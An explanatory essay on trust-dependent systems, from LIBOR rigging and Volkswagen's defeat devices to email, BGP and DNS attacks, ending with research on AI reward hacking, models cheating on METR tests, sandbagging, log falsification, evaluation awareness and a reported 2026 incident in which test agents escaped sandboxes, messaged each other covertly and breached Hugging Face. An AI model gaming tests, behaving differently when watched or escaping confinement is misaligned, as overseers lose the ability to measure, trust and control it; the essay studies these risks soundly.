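LIBOR was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rates at which it could borrow. For most of the 2000s the dollar panel had 16 members, and the day's rate was the average of the middle eight estimates. A bank did not need to have borrowed anything at the rate it gave. The design therefore relied on a trust assumption, meaning that it depended on participants being honest but had no check that they were.

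The British Bankers' Association began publishing Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, in 1986. By 2012 it was the reference rate for contracts worth at least $300 trillion, according to the Wheatley Review, which the British government had commissioned. A change of one hundredth of a percentage point would shift about $30 billion a year between the two sides of those contracts. The banks whose estimates were used to set the rate held many of the contracts themselves.

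Leaving out the extreme estimates limits one bank's influence on the average but does not remove it. If a bank moves its estimate from the middle of the range to the top, a higher estimate from another bank takes its place among the eight that are averaged. If that estimate is 0.04 percentage points higher than the one it replaces, the average rises by an eighth of that, or 0.005 points. A trader due to receive three months' interest on $100 billion would gain $1.25 million.

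The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, found that Barclays traders had made 257 requests for favourable estimates of LIBOR and its euro equivalent between 2005 and 2009. Barclays also lowered its estimates during the financial crisis, because a high one could suggest that other banks were afraid to lend to it. Dropping the extreme estimates gave little protection against this, because every bank on the panel had the same reason to go low. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million, and several other banks later paid more.

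Courts have disagreed about how much of this was criminal. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader who had served more than five years in prison, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. It is also hard to say how far the published rate moved, because nobody knows what honest estimates would have been. But the conflict of interest is clear, and regulators moved most contracts to rates calculated from actual transactions. The panel for dollar LIBOR closed in June 2023.

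### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Outsiders controlled the emissions tests on Volkswagen's cars, and the measurements were accurate, but the cars could detect when they were being tested. In an official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a published sequence of speeds. The result is a good guide to pollution on the road only if the car behaves the same way in both places.

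Volkswagen admitted in its US guilty plea that its engineers had found they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They wrote software that turned the emission controls up during tests and down on the road. Volkswagen could sell the cars in the United States only if they passed the test, and buyers could not notice the difference.

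In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken with portable instruments in ordinary driving. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which shows that a diesel could do so, though the BMW was larger and more expensive.

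Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception only in September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval for its next models. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was on test rollers. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

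More laboratory tests would not have helped, since the car would have passed all of them. Any test that its subject can detect has this problem, and some AI models can now detect evaluations. Regulators also had a precedent, since seven makers of truck engines had settled similar American charges in 1998 at a cost of about $1 billion. In 2017 the European Union added road tests for new car models, which are much harder to distinguish from normal driving.

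### When high stakes work

The cases so far are a biased sample, because a target that works produces no scandal. From about 2000, the English health service published hospitals' waiting times, set maximum waits and threatened to dismiss managers whose hospitals exceeded them. Scotland has a similar health service but did not adopt this policy. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland and found that the English policy shortened waits. It found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

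England also required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Doctors rushed to beat the deadline and admitted some patients they would otherwise have sent home. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye nevertheless estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the target cut the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their death rate by 14%. Doctors gamed the measure to some extent, but faster treatment helped patients whatever the doctors' reason for it.

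A target for ambulances had worse side effects. Crews were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that inspectors found about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. Changing a time on a form takes little effort and helps no patient, whereas a hospital usually has to treat people to shorten a queue. The ambulance services also recorded their own times, much as banks supplied their own estimates for LIBOR.

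Evidence from American schools is similarly mixed. No Child Left Behind, a federal law of 2002, required every state to hold schools accountable for test results. Some states had already been doing so, and *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared them with states that had not. It used a national test that had no consequences for teachers or schools, so teachers had little reason to coach pupils for it. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The law had no clear effect on reading.

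The national test could serve as a check because nobody's job depended on it, and it would lose that advantage if a state began to pay bonuses based on its scores. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends choosing metrics closer to the true goal, but considers some forms of the problem unavoidable. A closer metric is still a proxy, and when enough depends on it, people have a reason to look for the ways it still differs from the goal.

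The same test can also have different effects depending on how the stakes are set. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adult life. Pupils at high schools that risked the lowest official rating scored better, were more likely to have a degree years later, and earned more at 25. Schools competing for a higher rating produced no overall benefit. They were more likely to place low-scoring pupils in special education, where their scores didn't count towards the rating, and those pupils later had less education and lower earnings.

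## When adversaries arrive: email, internet routing and domain names

LIBOR depended on banks reporting their own borrowing costs honestly. Three of the internet's basic protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange messages, also depended on honesty. Email systems accepted whatever sender's name a message carried. Routers accepted a network's claim about which addresses it could reach, and the domain name system accepted the first reply that looked right. This did little harm in the internet's early years because hardly anyone had a reason to send false information.

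### What the designers wanted

DARPA, a US Department of Defense research agency, sponsored the internet's first protocols. David Clark's *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988) ranked seven goals that guided their design. The most important was that communication should continue when networks or the machines connecting them failed. Connecting a new computer with little effort came sixth, and tracking who used which resources came last. Clark explained that an army at war cares more about using whatever resources it has than about accounting for them in detail. He thought designers of a commercial network would have reversed the order.

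The list does not include security, which Clark found "somewhat odd" when he added comments to the paper in 2013. He also noticed that the passage on surviving failures contained no hint that someone might cause them on purpose. Around 2008 he had drawn up a new list for a future internet, with security at the top.

The omission is easier to understand given how small the internet was. According to Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP*, when Jonathan Postel wrote the standard for email in 1982, the internet connected a few military sites, universities and company laboratories, and the participants could all recognise one another. Connections were slow and often broke, so lost messages were a more pressing problem than false ones.

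Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the weaknesses in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989). He looked for flaws in the protocols themselves, which affect even programs that follow the rules, and left out programming errors. Accidents had given him the idea. He recalled in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* (2004) that "anything that could happen by accident could be done deliberately". Bell Labs used ordinary computers to direct traffic between its networks, and a mistake in setting one up could cut off many others. Once someone plugged a new workstation into the wrong network, and it assigned itself the address of the machine that connected that network to the rest of the company.

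One of the attacks in the 1989 paper targeted programs that admitted any user whose connection seemed to come from a trusted machine. TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, numbers the data it carries so that the receiver can put it in order. An impostor could fake the trusted machine's address but would not see the replies, so had to guess the number the other side had started counting from. On many systems that number rose in regular steps, which made it easy to guess. The programs relied on the numbers being hard to predict, which TCP's designers had never promised. The attack received little attention until a few years later, when the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it to break into a researcher's computers.

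### Email

Email travels between servers by SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The sending server gives a return address, like the one on an envelope, and the recipient's address, then transmits the message. The message has its own "From" line, which is the one the recipient sees. SMTP lets the sender write anything in both the return address and the "From" line.

In the 1990s businesses and the public joined the internet, and some of the newcomers could make money from unwanted mail. If one recipient in 100,000 responds to an advertisement and spends $20, a thousand messages will almost certainly earn nothing, but ten million will bring in about $2,000 and cost little to send. A false address protects the sender from complaints. In a note on good practice for mail operators, Hutzler, Crocker and colleagues named spam and worms as the most obvious abuses of email.

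People also forged mail to commit fraud. Bellovin mentions a false announcement sent to a newswire for investors, which pushed up a company's share price so that the forger could sell at the peak. Phishers target ordinary users, sending messages that appear to come from a bank or another trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money.

The repair consists of three additions to SMTP, all of which use records that the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web name, publishes in the domain name system:

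- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send the domain's mail. The receiver checks the list for the domain in the return address, so a forger can put a domain of their own there and the bank's name in the visible "From" line. The blogger qua3k, in *Email (In)security*, calls SPF alone "almost useless" against spoofing for this reason.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message, and the receiver checks it with a key that the signing domain publishes. But the signing domain can also differ from the one the recipient sees.
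- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the visible one. The owner also states whether receivers should deliver, set aside or reject messages that fail.

By 2026 large senders routinely used SPF, DKIM and DMARC, partly because a few companies run most people's mailboxes and can insist on them. Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mailboxes in 2025. Senders can still comply while using their DMARC record to ask receivers to take no action against forgeries.

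Bellovin predicted in 2004 that authenticating senders would not stop spam, because proof of who sent a message does not show that the recipient wants it. Spammers can register domains and sign their mail correctly. The first phishing attempt he knew of accurately gave its source as paypa1.com, with the digit 1 in place of the last letter. He was right that a receiver also needs to know whether a domain deserves trust, but he underrated authentication, which lets a receiver reliably link messages to a domain and judge the domain by its past behaviour.

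### Routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, called autonomous systems, each with its own number. Through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), a network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass this information on to their own neighbours. If two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block because it is more specific.

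BGP, the internet's routing protocol, does not require a network to prove that it holds the addresses it announces. The IETF's *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (2006) describes BGP as designed "before the Internet environment became perilous". Checking a neighbouring network's identity is not enough, because the neighbour may be, in Bellovin's words, "deceived rather than dishonest". The same difficulty arises in prompt injection, when an honest user gives an AI model a document containing someone else's instructions.

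On 25 April 1997 a small provider with the network number 7007 disrupted much of the internet by mistake. Vincent Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, told other operators that a customer had sent the company's router about 23,000 routes at 11:30 a.m. The company had no filter to limit what that customer could announce. For reasons Bono could not explain, the router split the routes into smaller blocks and erased the record of the networks they had passed through. The list grew to more than 73,000 routes, all of which seemed to start at network 7007. Routers elsewhere preferred the smaller blocks, so they sent network 7007 traffic meant for other networks.

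Bono's staff cut the connection to Sprint, a large carrier, within 15 minutes. At 12:15 they unplugged everything. Ten minutes later Sprint called to say it was still receiving routes from the unplugged router. Other networks' routers kept passing the false routes to one another, and some lasted until about 7 p.m. After a smaller leak that June, Andrew Partan (1997), in *Re: Routing problems at sprintnap?*, reported that Cisco had fixed the fault that let dead routes persist but that some operators had not installed the new software.

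Bono doubted he could repeat the accident if he tried. An attacker would not need to reproduce the router fault, because announcing false routes directly is much simpler. On the day of the accident, Dave Van Allen warned in *RE: Wow, AS7007!* (1997) that nearly anyone with a BGP router could wreck the world's routing tables.

The YouTube outage of 24 February 2008 was partly deliberate. Pakistan's government had ordered providers to block the site, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a block of 256 addresses that included YouTube's. It meant to divert only Pakistani users, but the announcement also reached its carrier in Hong Kong, PCCW, which passed it on. Routers around the world used the false route because it covered a smaller block than YouTube's announcement, which covered 1,024 addresses. *YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry, shows that the false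 route reached its full spread within two minutes.

YouTube took 80 minutes to announce its own route to the same 256 addresses. It then announced routes to two blocks of 128, which should have overridden the false route everywhere, but only 21 of the networks that report to RIPE NCC received them, compared with 105 for the block of 256. The outage ended when PCCW withdrew the false route, two and a quarter hours after it first appeared. Telecom companies in Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022 made much the same mistake when they tried to block Twitter, according to *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* (Doug Madory, 2023).

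By 2004 spammers were hijacking IP addresses on purpose. They announced a route to a block of addresses, sent their mail from it and withdrew the route before anyone could trace them. Madory describes an operation discovered in 2013 that diverted traffic for governments and American credit card companies through Belarus, where someone could have read or altered it.

Thieves have hijacked routes to steal cryptocurrency since at least 2014, according to Madory. In 2022, thieves stole from customers of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange's website loaded some of its code from another company's server, and the thieves announced that server's addresses. Browsers would normally have rejected the thieves' server because it lacked a certificate, a signed statement that a server belongs to the domain it claims. So the thieves asked a certificate authority for one. The authority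 tried to confirm that they controlled the domain by contacting the server, but the hijacked route took its request to the thieves' machine instead. The authority then issued a valid certificate, and the thieves stole about $2 million in a few hours, even though the exchange and the company whose server it used had both followed current security practice.

#### Signed routes

The main repair for BGP is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a route origin authorization (ROA), a record that specifies which network may announce the block and how small the announced pieces may be. In route origin validation, other networks compare announcements with these records and reject those that conflict. If YouTube had published such a record, networks that made the comparison would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's announcement.

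On 1 May 2024, 27 years after the AS 7007 accident, signed records covered most IPv4 routes (those using the older, still common form of internet address) for the first time, as Madory and Snijders reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). The share of valid routes had risen to 60.3% by February 2026, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. But only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points could have invalid routes rejected.

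Protection is better than that second figure suggests, because a large carrier that rejects an invalid route also keeps it from many smaller networks. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

Origin validation checks only where a route claims to start. In 2018 the Nigerian company MainOne mistakenly passed on other networks' routes, and China Telecom accepted them, which sent traffic for several large services through China. Origin validation could not have caught the error because the routes still named the right origin. In 2022 an attacker stole from users of the cryptocurrency service Celer Bridge by adding Amazon's network number to a false route, so that Amazon seemed to be its origin. A newer record, ASPA, lists a network's providers so that others can detect impossible paths. Only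 about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

### Domain names

When someone types a web address, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the server responsible for that domain and keeps the reply for a period that the domain's owner sets, often hours or a day. Each query carries a 16-bit identifier, one of 65,536 possible numbers, and the resolver accepts a reply only if its identifier matches.

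An attacker can send the resolver forged replies before the real one arrives. If one of them has the right number, the resolver stores the false address and directs all its users there. This is called cache poisoning. Christoph Schuba described the weakness in a 1993 master's thesis. For years it seemed minor, because if the real reply arrived first, the attacker had to wait until the stored answer expired before trying again.

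In 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for a name that does not exist, such as aaa1.example.com, and floods it with forged replies. If none of them matches before the real reply arrives, the attacker tries again with aaa2.example.com, which the resolver has not stored either. The made-up name is of no use to the attacker, but the forged reply also gives the attacker's address as that of the server for all of example.com.

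If the attacker gets 100 forged replies in before the real one, each with a different number, the chance of winning one race is 100 in 65,536, or about 0.15%. The chance of winning at least one of 1,000 races is:

1 − (1 − 100/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A thousand races would take nearly three years at one a day, but only 100 seconds at ten a second. In *Re: Dan Kaminsky*, Paul Vixie (2009) described this as a change from a "once-per-TTL" problem to a "once-per-packet" one, where the TTL is how long a resolver keeps an answer. Vixie had worked on BIND, widely used resolver software, and had earlier thought the risk too small to justify a complicated defence. He had a good case as long as attackers were assumed to get only one attempt per TTL. The identifier was no shorter in 2008 than in 1993, but attackers had learned to make as many attempts as they liked.

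The quick repair was to send each question from a randomly chosen port, a number that identifies which program on a computer a message is for. Many resolvers had always used a single port. A forged reply now had to match the port as well, which added as many as 16 bits of uncertainty, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). The table gives the time an attacker needs for an even chance of success, assuming 100 forged replies per race and the full 16 extra bits.

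| What the attacker must guess | One race a day | Ten races a second |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 454 days | 45 seconds |
| Identifier and port | About 82,000 years | About 34 days |

Attackers with faster connections could succeed in less than 34 days, and some office and home routers replaced the random ports with predictable ones. But an operator has far more time to notice 34 days of flooding than 45 seconds of it. CERT had begun telling software makers about the problem in April 2008, and many released their updates together on 8 July, a month before Kaminsky was due to explain the attack in public.

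ISC, the maker of BIND, warned in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008) that the only full solution was DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the domain name system. The owner of a domain signs its records, and resolvers check the signatures using keys that the level above authenticates. Guessing a number is no longer enough, because the attacker would also have to forge a signature. The top level of the system has had signatures since 2010, but most domain names still lack them.

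Bellovin warned in 1989 that a combined attack on domain names and routing "can be catastrophic", because an intruder could intercept requests for addresses and answer them falsely. In 2018 thieves did this to users of MyEtherWallet, a site for managing cryptocurrency. They announced routes to addresses belonging to Amazon's domain name service, answered requests for the site with the address of a copy, and emptied the accounts of people who logged in there. Randomised ports could not have helped, because the thieves received the requests themselves and could read every number in them. Madory notes that DNSSEC would have stopped the attack. Browsers warned users, but many clicked past the warning.

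### Accidents as warnings

The AS 7007 leak was an accident that showed what a false route could do, and the operator apologised and helped to end it. But accidents are a poor guide to what an attack will look like. Bono's router diverted traffic from all over the internet, and his phone rang all afternoon, while the spammers who hijacked addresses for a short time tried not to be noticed. An attacker who chooses the target and the moment can do more harm with one false route than a faulty router does with thousands.

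Repairs that stop mistakes can fail against attackers. When an operator announces the wrong addresses by mistake, the route carries the operator's own network number, and origin validation catches the error. The Celer Bridge attacker knew about this check and put in a network number that would pass it.

It can be hard to tell an attack from an accident. Madory points out that attackers may disguise their work as an accident. Suspicion can also be misplaced. China Telecom had a reputation for diverting traffic after several leaks between 2010 and 2019, but Kentik found no major leak by a Chinese telecom company since China Telecom joined an industry routing-safety programme in late 2020. Kentik takes this as a sign that many of the earlier incidents came from poor safeguards. That is plausible, but a company that had been diverting traffic deliberately might also have stopped because it was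 under scrutiny.

Publicity helps attackers too. On the day of the YouTube outage, Bellovin wrote in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) that professionals had long known about the danger, but now "the whole world has been told". He wanted operators to start fixing the problem before someone hijacked a more important site.

Warnings about domain names and email came more from researchers than from accidents. Schuba's thesis appeared 15 years before the emergency updates of 2008, and Bellovin's paper described forged mail before spam was common. People had good descriptions of all three flaws but still took decades to repair them.

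### Why repair takes decades

Port randomisation spread much faster than DNSSEC or RPKI because an operator that adopted it protected its own users even if no one else did. Vixie recalled, though, that the change crashed operating systems and firewalls.

DNSSEC and RPKI protect only when one party signs and another checks the signature. If 10% of address holders sign their routes and 10% of networks check them, independently of one another, signatures protect only 1% of combinations of route and network. APNIC's figures for February 2026 give about 16% (0.603 × 0.266), not counting the protection that large carriers give to others. Early adopters therefore pay the full cost of deployment but get little of the benefit, so everyone has a reason to wait.

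Checking is also riskier than signing. APNIC reports that operators delay checking because they fear blocking genuine traffic. The fear is reasonable, since 2% of IPv4 routes were invalid in February 2026. Most often, the signed record for a route named a different network from the one announcing it. Some of these invalid routes will be honest mistakes, and a network that rejects them may cut its customers off from working services. North Korea's internet has only four routes, and an error in a new signed record took all of it offline.

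Old systems also have to keep working. Mail that a university forwards to a graduate arrives from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list. A mailing list that adds a line to each message breaks the message's DKIM signature. Rejecting every message that fails these checks therefore loses genuine mail, but accepting them can let forged mail through. The managers of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, could set a date in 1983 for all its few hundred computers to change protocols, but nobody can do that for today's internet, which has billions of devices and no central owner.

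Large organisations can break the deadlock. Between April and July 2026, China's internet registry published signed records for the country's biggest providers, which raised the share of Chinese routes with such records from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik. Google and Yahoo had similar power over bulk senders of email. These cases suggest that much of the delay came from weak incentives, since the technology had existed for years.

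### The case for leaving out the checks

Free Software Magazine argues that SMTP's emphasis on reliability over security was reasonable in 1982 and helped it spread. Anyone who ran a mail server could exchange messages with everyone else without needing permission or a key, and a safer protocol would have protected few people if it had not been widely adopted.

Routing offers better evidence for this view. BGP replaced an older protocol, EGP, which Bellovin considered reasonably secure because every outside network had to connect to a single central one. BGP removed that restriction, which let the internet grow to its present size but also made false routes easier to spread.

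Strong checks would also have been expensive. Bellovin's 1989 paper describes encryption devices as costly, often slow and hard to administer, and notes the lack of cheap public-key signatures. The designers could not have built today's RPKI or DKIM into the original protocols at an acceptable price.

But some protection would have added very little overhead and kept nobody out. A 32-bit identifier would have added two bytes to each domain name message and made guessing about as hard as port randomisation did in 2008. Operators could also have filtered their customers' routes from the start, as Bono's company did after its accident.

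## Growing AI capability as a trigger

The flaws in email and internet routing became dangerous when people arrived who could profit from them. A flaw in the way developers train, test or confine an AI model can become dangerous as the model becomes more capable, even if no one new arrives. A badly written goal may do no harm while the model isn't capable enough to exploit it, and a test environment with a security gap can contain a model that never finds the gap. A more capable model changes the conditions in which the goal and the environment have to work, and the people who wrote the goal or built the environment often made that change themselves.

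### Flawed goals and abler agents

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, a program scores them with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward is nearly always a proxy for what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable AI systems exploit flawed rewards more in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic rules, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained neural networks on these rewards, then scored the networks' behavior against the intended goals. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network,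 by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal included short journeys, but the reward was based on average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars average 20 metres per second when they all merge, but 18 can drive at 25 if the other two stay on the ramp. Stopping those two raises the average to 22.5, even though their passengers make no progress.

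For five of the nine rewards, more capable networks did worse on the true goal, and for four of those the drop was sudden. In most cases the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so a developer who had checked only small networks would have had good reason to trust the flawed one. The problem was hard to see in small networks, as it was on the Millennium Bridge with 100 people on it.

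The other four rewards caused no such drop. One *Riverraid* reward encouraged the plane to stay alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the actual game because they passed more checkpoints. A flawed reward can therefore stay harmless if doing the job well is also the best way to increase that reward. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so we can't use their five out of nine to estimate how often real rewards fail.

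True performance can also decline gradually. Chatbot developers can't ask people to judge every answer, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and optimise the chatbot against its predictions. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. In the simplest method, the chatbot writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then follows this curve:

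gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and the gain is gone when *d* reaches 10. The proxy score has a much lower β, so it keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

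Because α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, Gao and colleagues could predict where the peak would be. A predictable peak is more reassuring than a sudden drop, but predicting it requires a gold score, which a real developer would have to pay people to provide. The chatbot in these runs always had 1.2 billion parameters, so the curves show the effect of optimising harder, not of using a larger model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same rise and fall occurs when developers train a model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

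### When cheating spoils the measurement

By 2026, cheating by AI models could make their abilities hard to measure. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how METR scored attempts to cheat.

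| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval in the second row is huge. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the top estimate is nearly seven working weeks.

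METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it skipped by finding the answer. METR judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also noted that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate does not prove that greater ability caused the cheating.

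*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the cause by testing successive versions of one model. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, which scores the model's answers, rewarded one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences.

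The difference in how often the copies use a given style shows whose preference they follow. Suppose the first copy, whose documents say that the grader likes the style, uses it in 70% of its answers, and the second copy, whose documents say that the grader dislikes it, uses it in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The actual gap tended to grow from the early versions of o3 to the late ones, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero.

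The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. Its tendency to keep that promise varied with whether the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty or completed tasks. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. But they suggest that more training of this kind can make a model more sensitive to its score, and so more likely to find flaws in the scoring.

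### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but AI models can develop the ability to recognise a test (evaluation awareness) without anyone intending it.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models out of covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They taught o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more aware of being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. In a separate check on conversations like those with real users, deception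 fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. Part of the improvement in the tests may have come from the model recognising them.

Models can also become more aware of being tested without being trained against deception. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, re-examined an experimental run in o3's training that aimed only to improve its abilities. In tests of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, it mentioned being in such a test in 2% of cases early in the run and 20.6% late in the run, even though the run itself contained no alignment tests. In tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero.

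As a model gets better at recognising tests, it can appear to behave better without changing how it acts in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 8.1%, and at 90% it falls to 1.9%, while the rate in real use stays at 10%.

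In the o3 run, misbehaviour stayed about as common as before or increased in many of the tests, which does not fit this pattern. A model may recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly which behaviour will score well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore also counted what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond what the test scenario mentions. They compared the model late in the run with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

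| Test | Metagaming, late in run | Metagaming, released model | Misbehaviour, late in run | Misbehaviour, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the log test means that the model became honest or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. Metagaming seems to be rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

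Researchers disagree about whether larger models are reliably more aware that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness grew with size as a power law across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes within each family, and found that awareness sometimes fell as size increased. So we can't be very confident that the power law will hold for future models.

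There is better evidence that the ability to recognise tests is common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, a classifier picked out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model can carry this information without acting on it, and Manek found that the internal signals were consistently stronger than any sign of them in behaviour.

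Developers have already lost some of their outside checks because of evaluation awareness. In February 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes what seems to be the same case, in which the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. In May, Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet seen.

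### Test environments built for weaker models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandboxes, but that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and combined several of them to get out.

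There had been warnings for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training used the package service to leave a note for others, and on 26 May another reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by agents took the service down. Security staff blocked one known route and rebuilt the service, but those leading the response did not know that the agents had been using it as a message board. Hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and each other. Those two months were a short incubation period in Turner's sense, with the evidence divided between teams.

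OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine over a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

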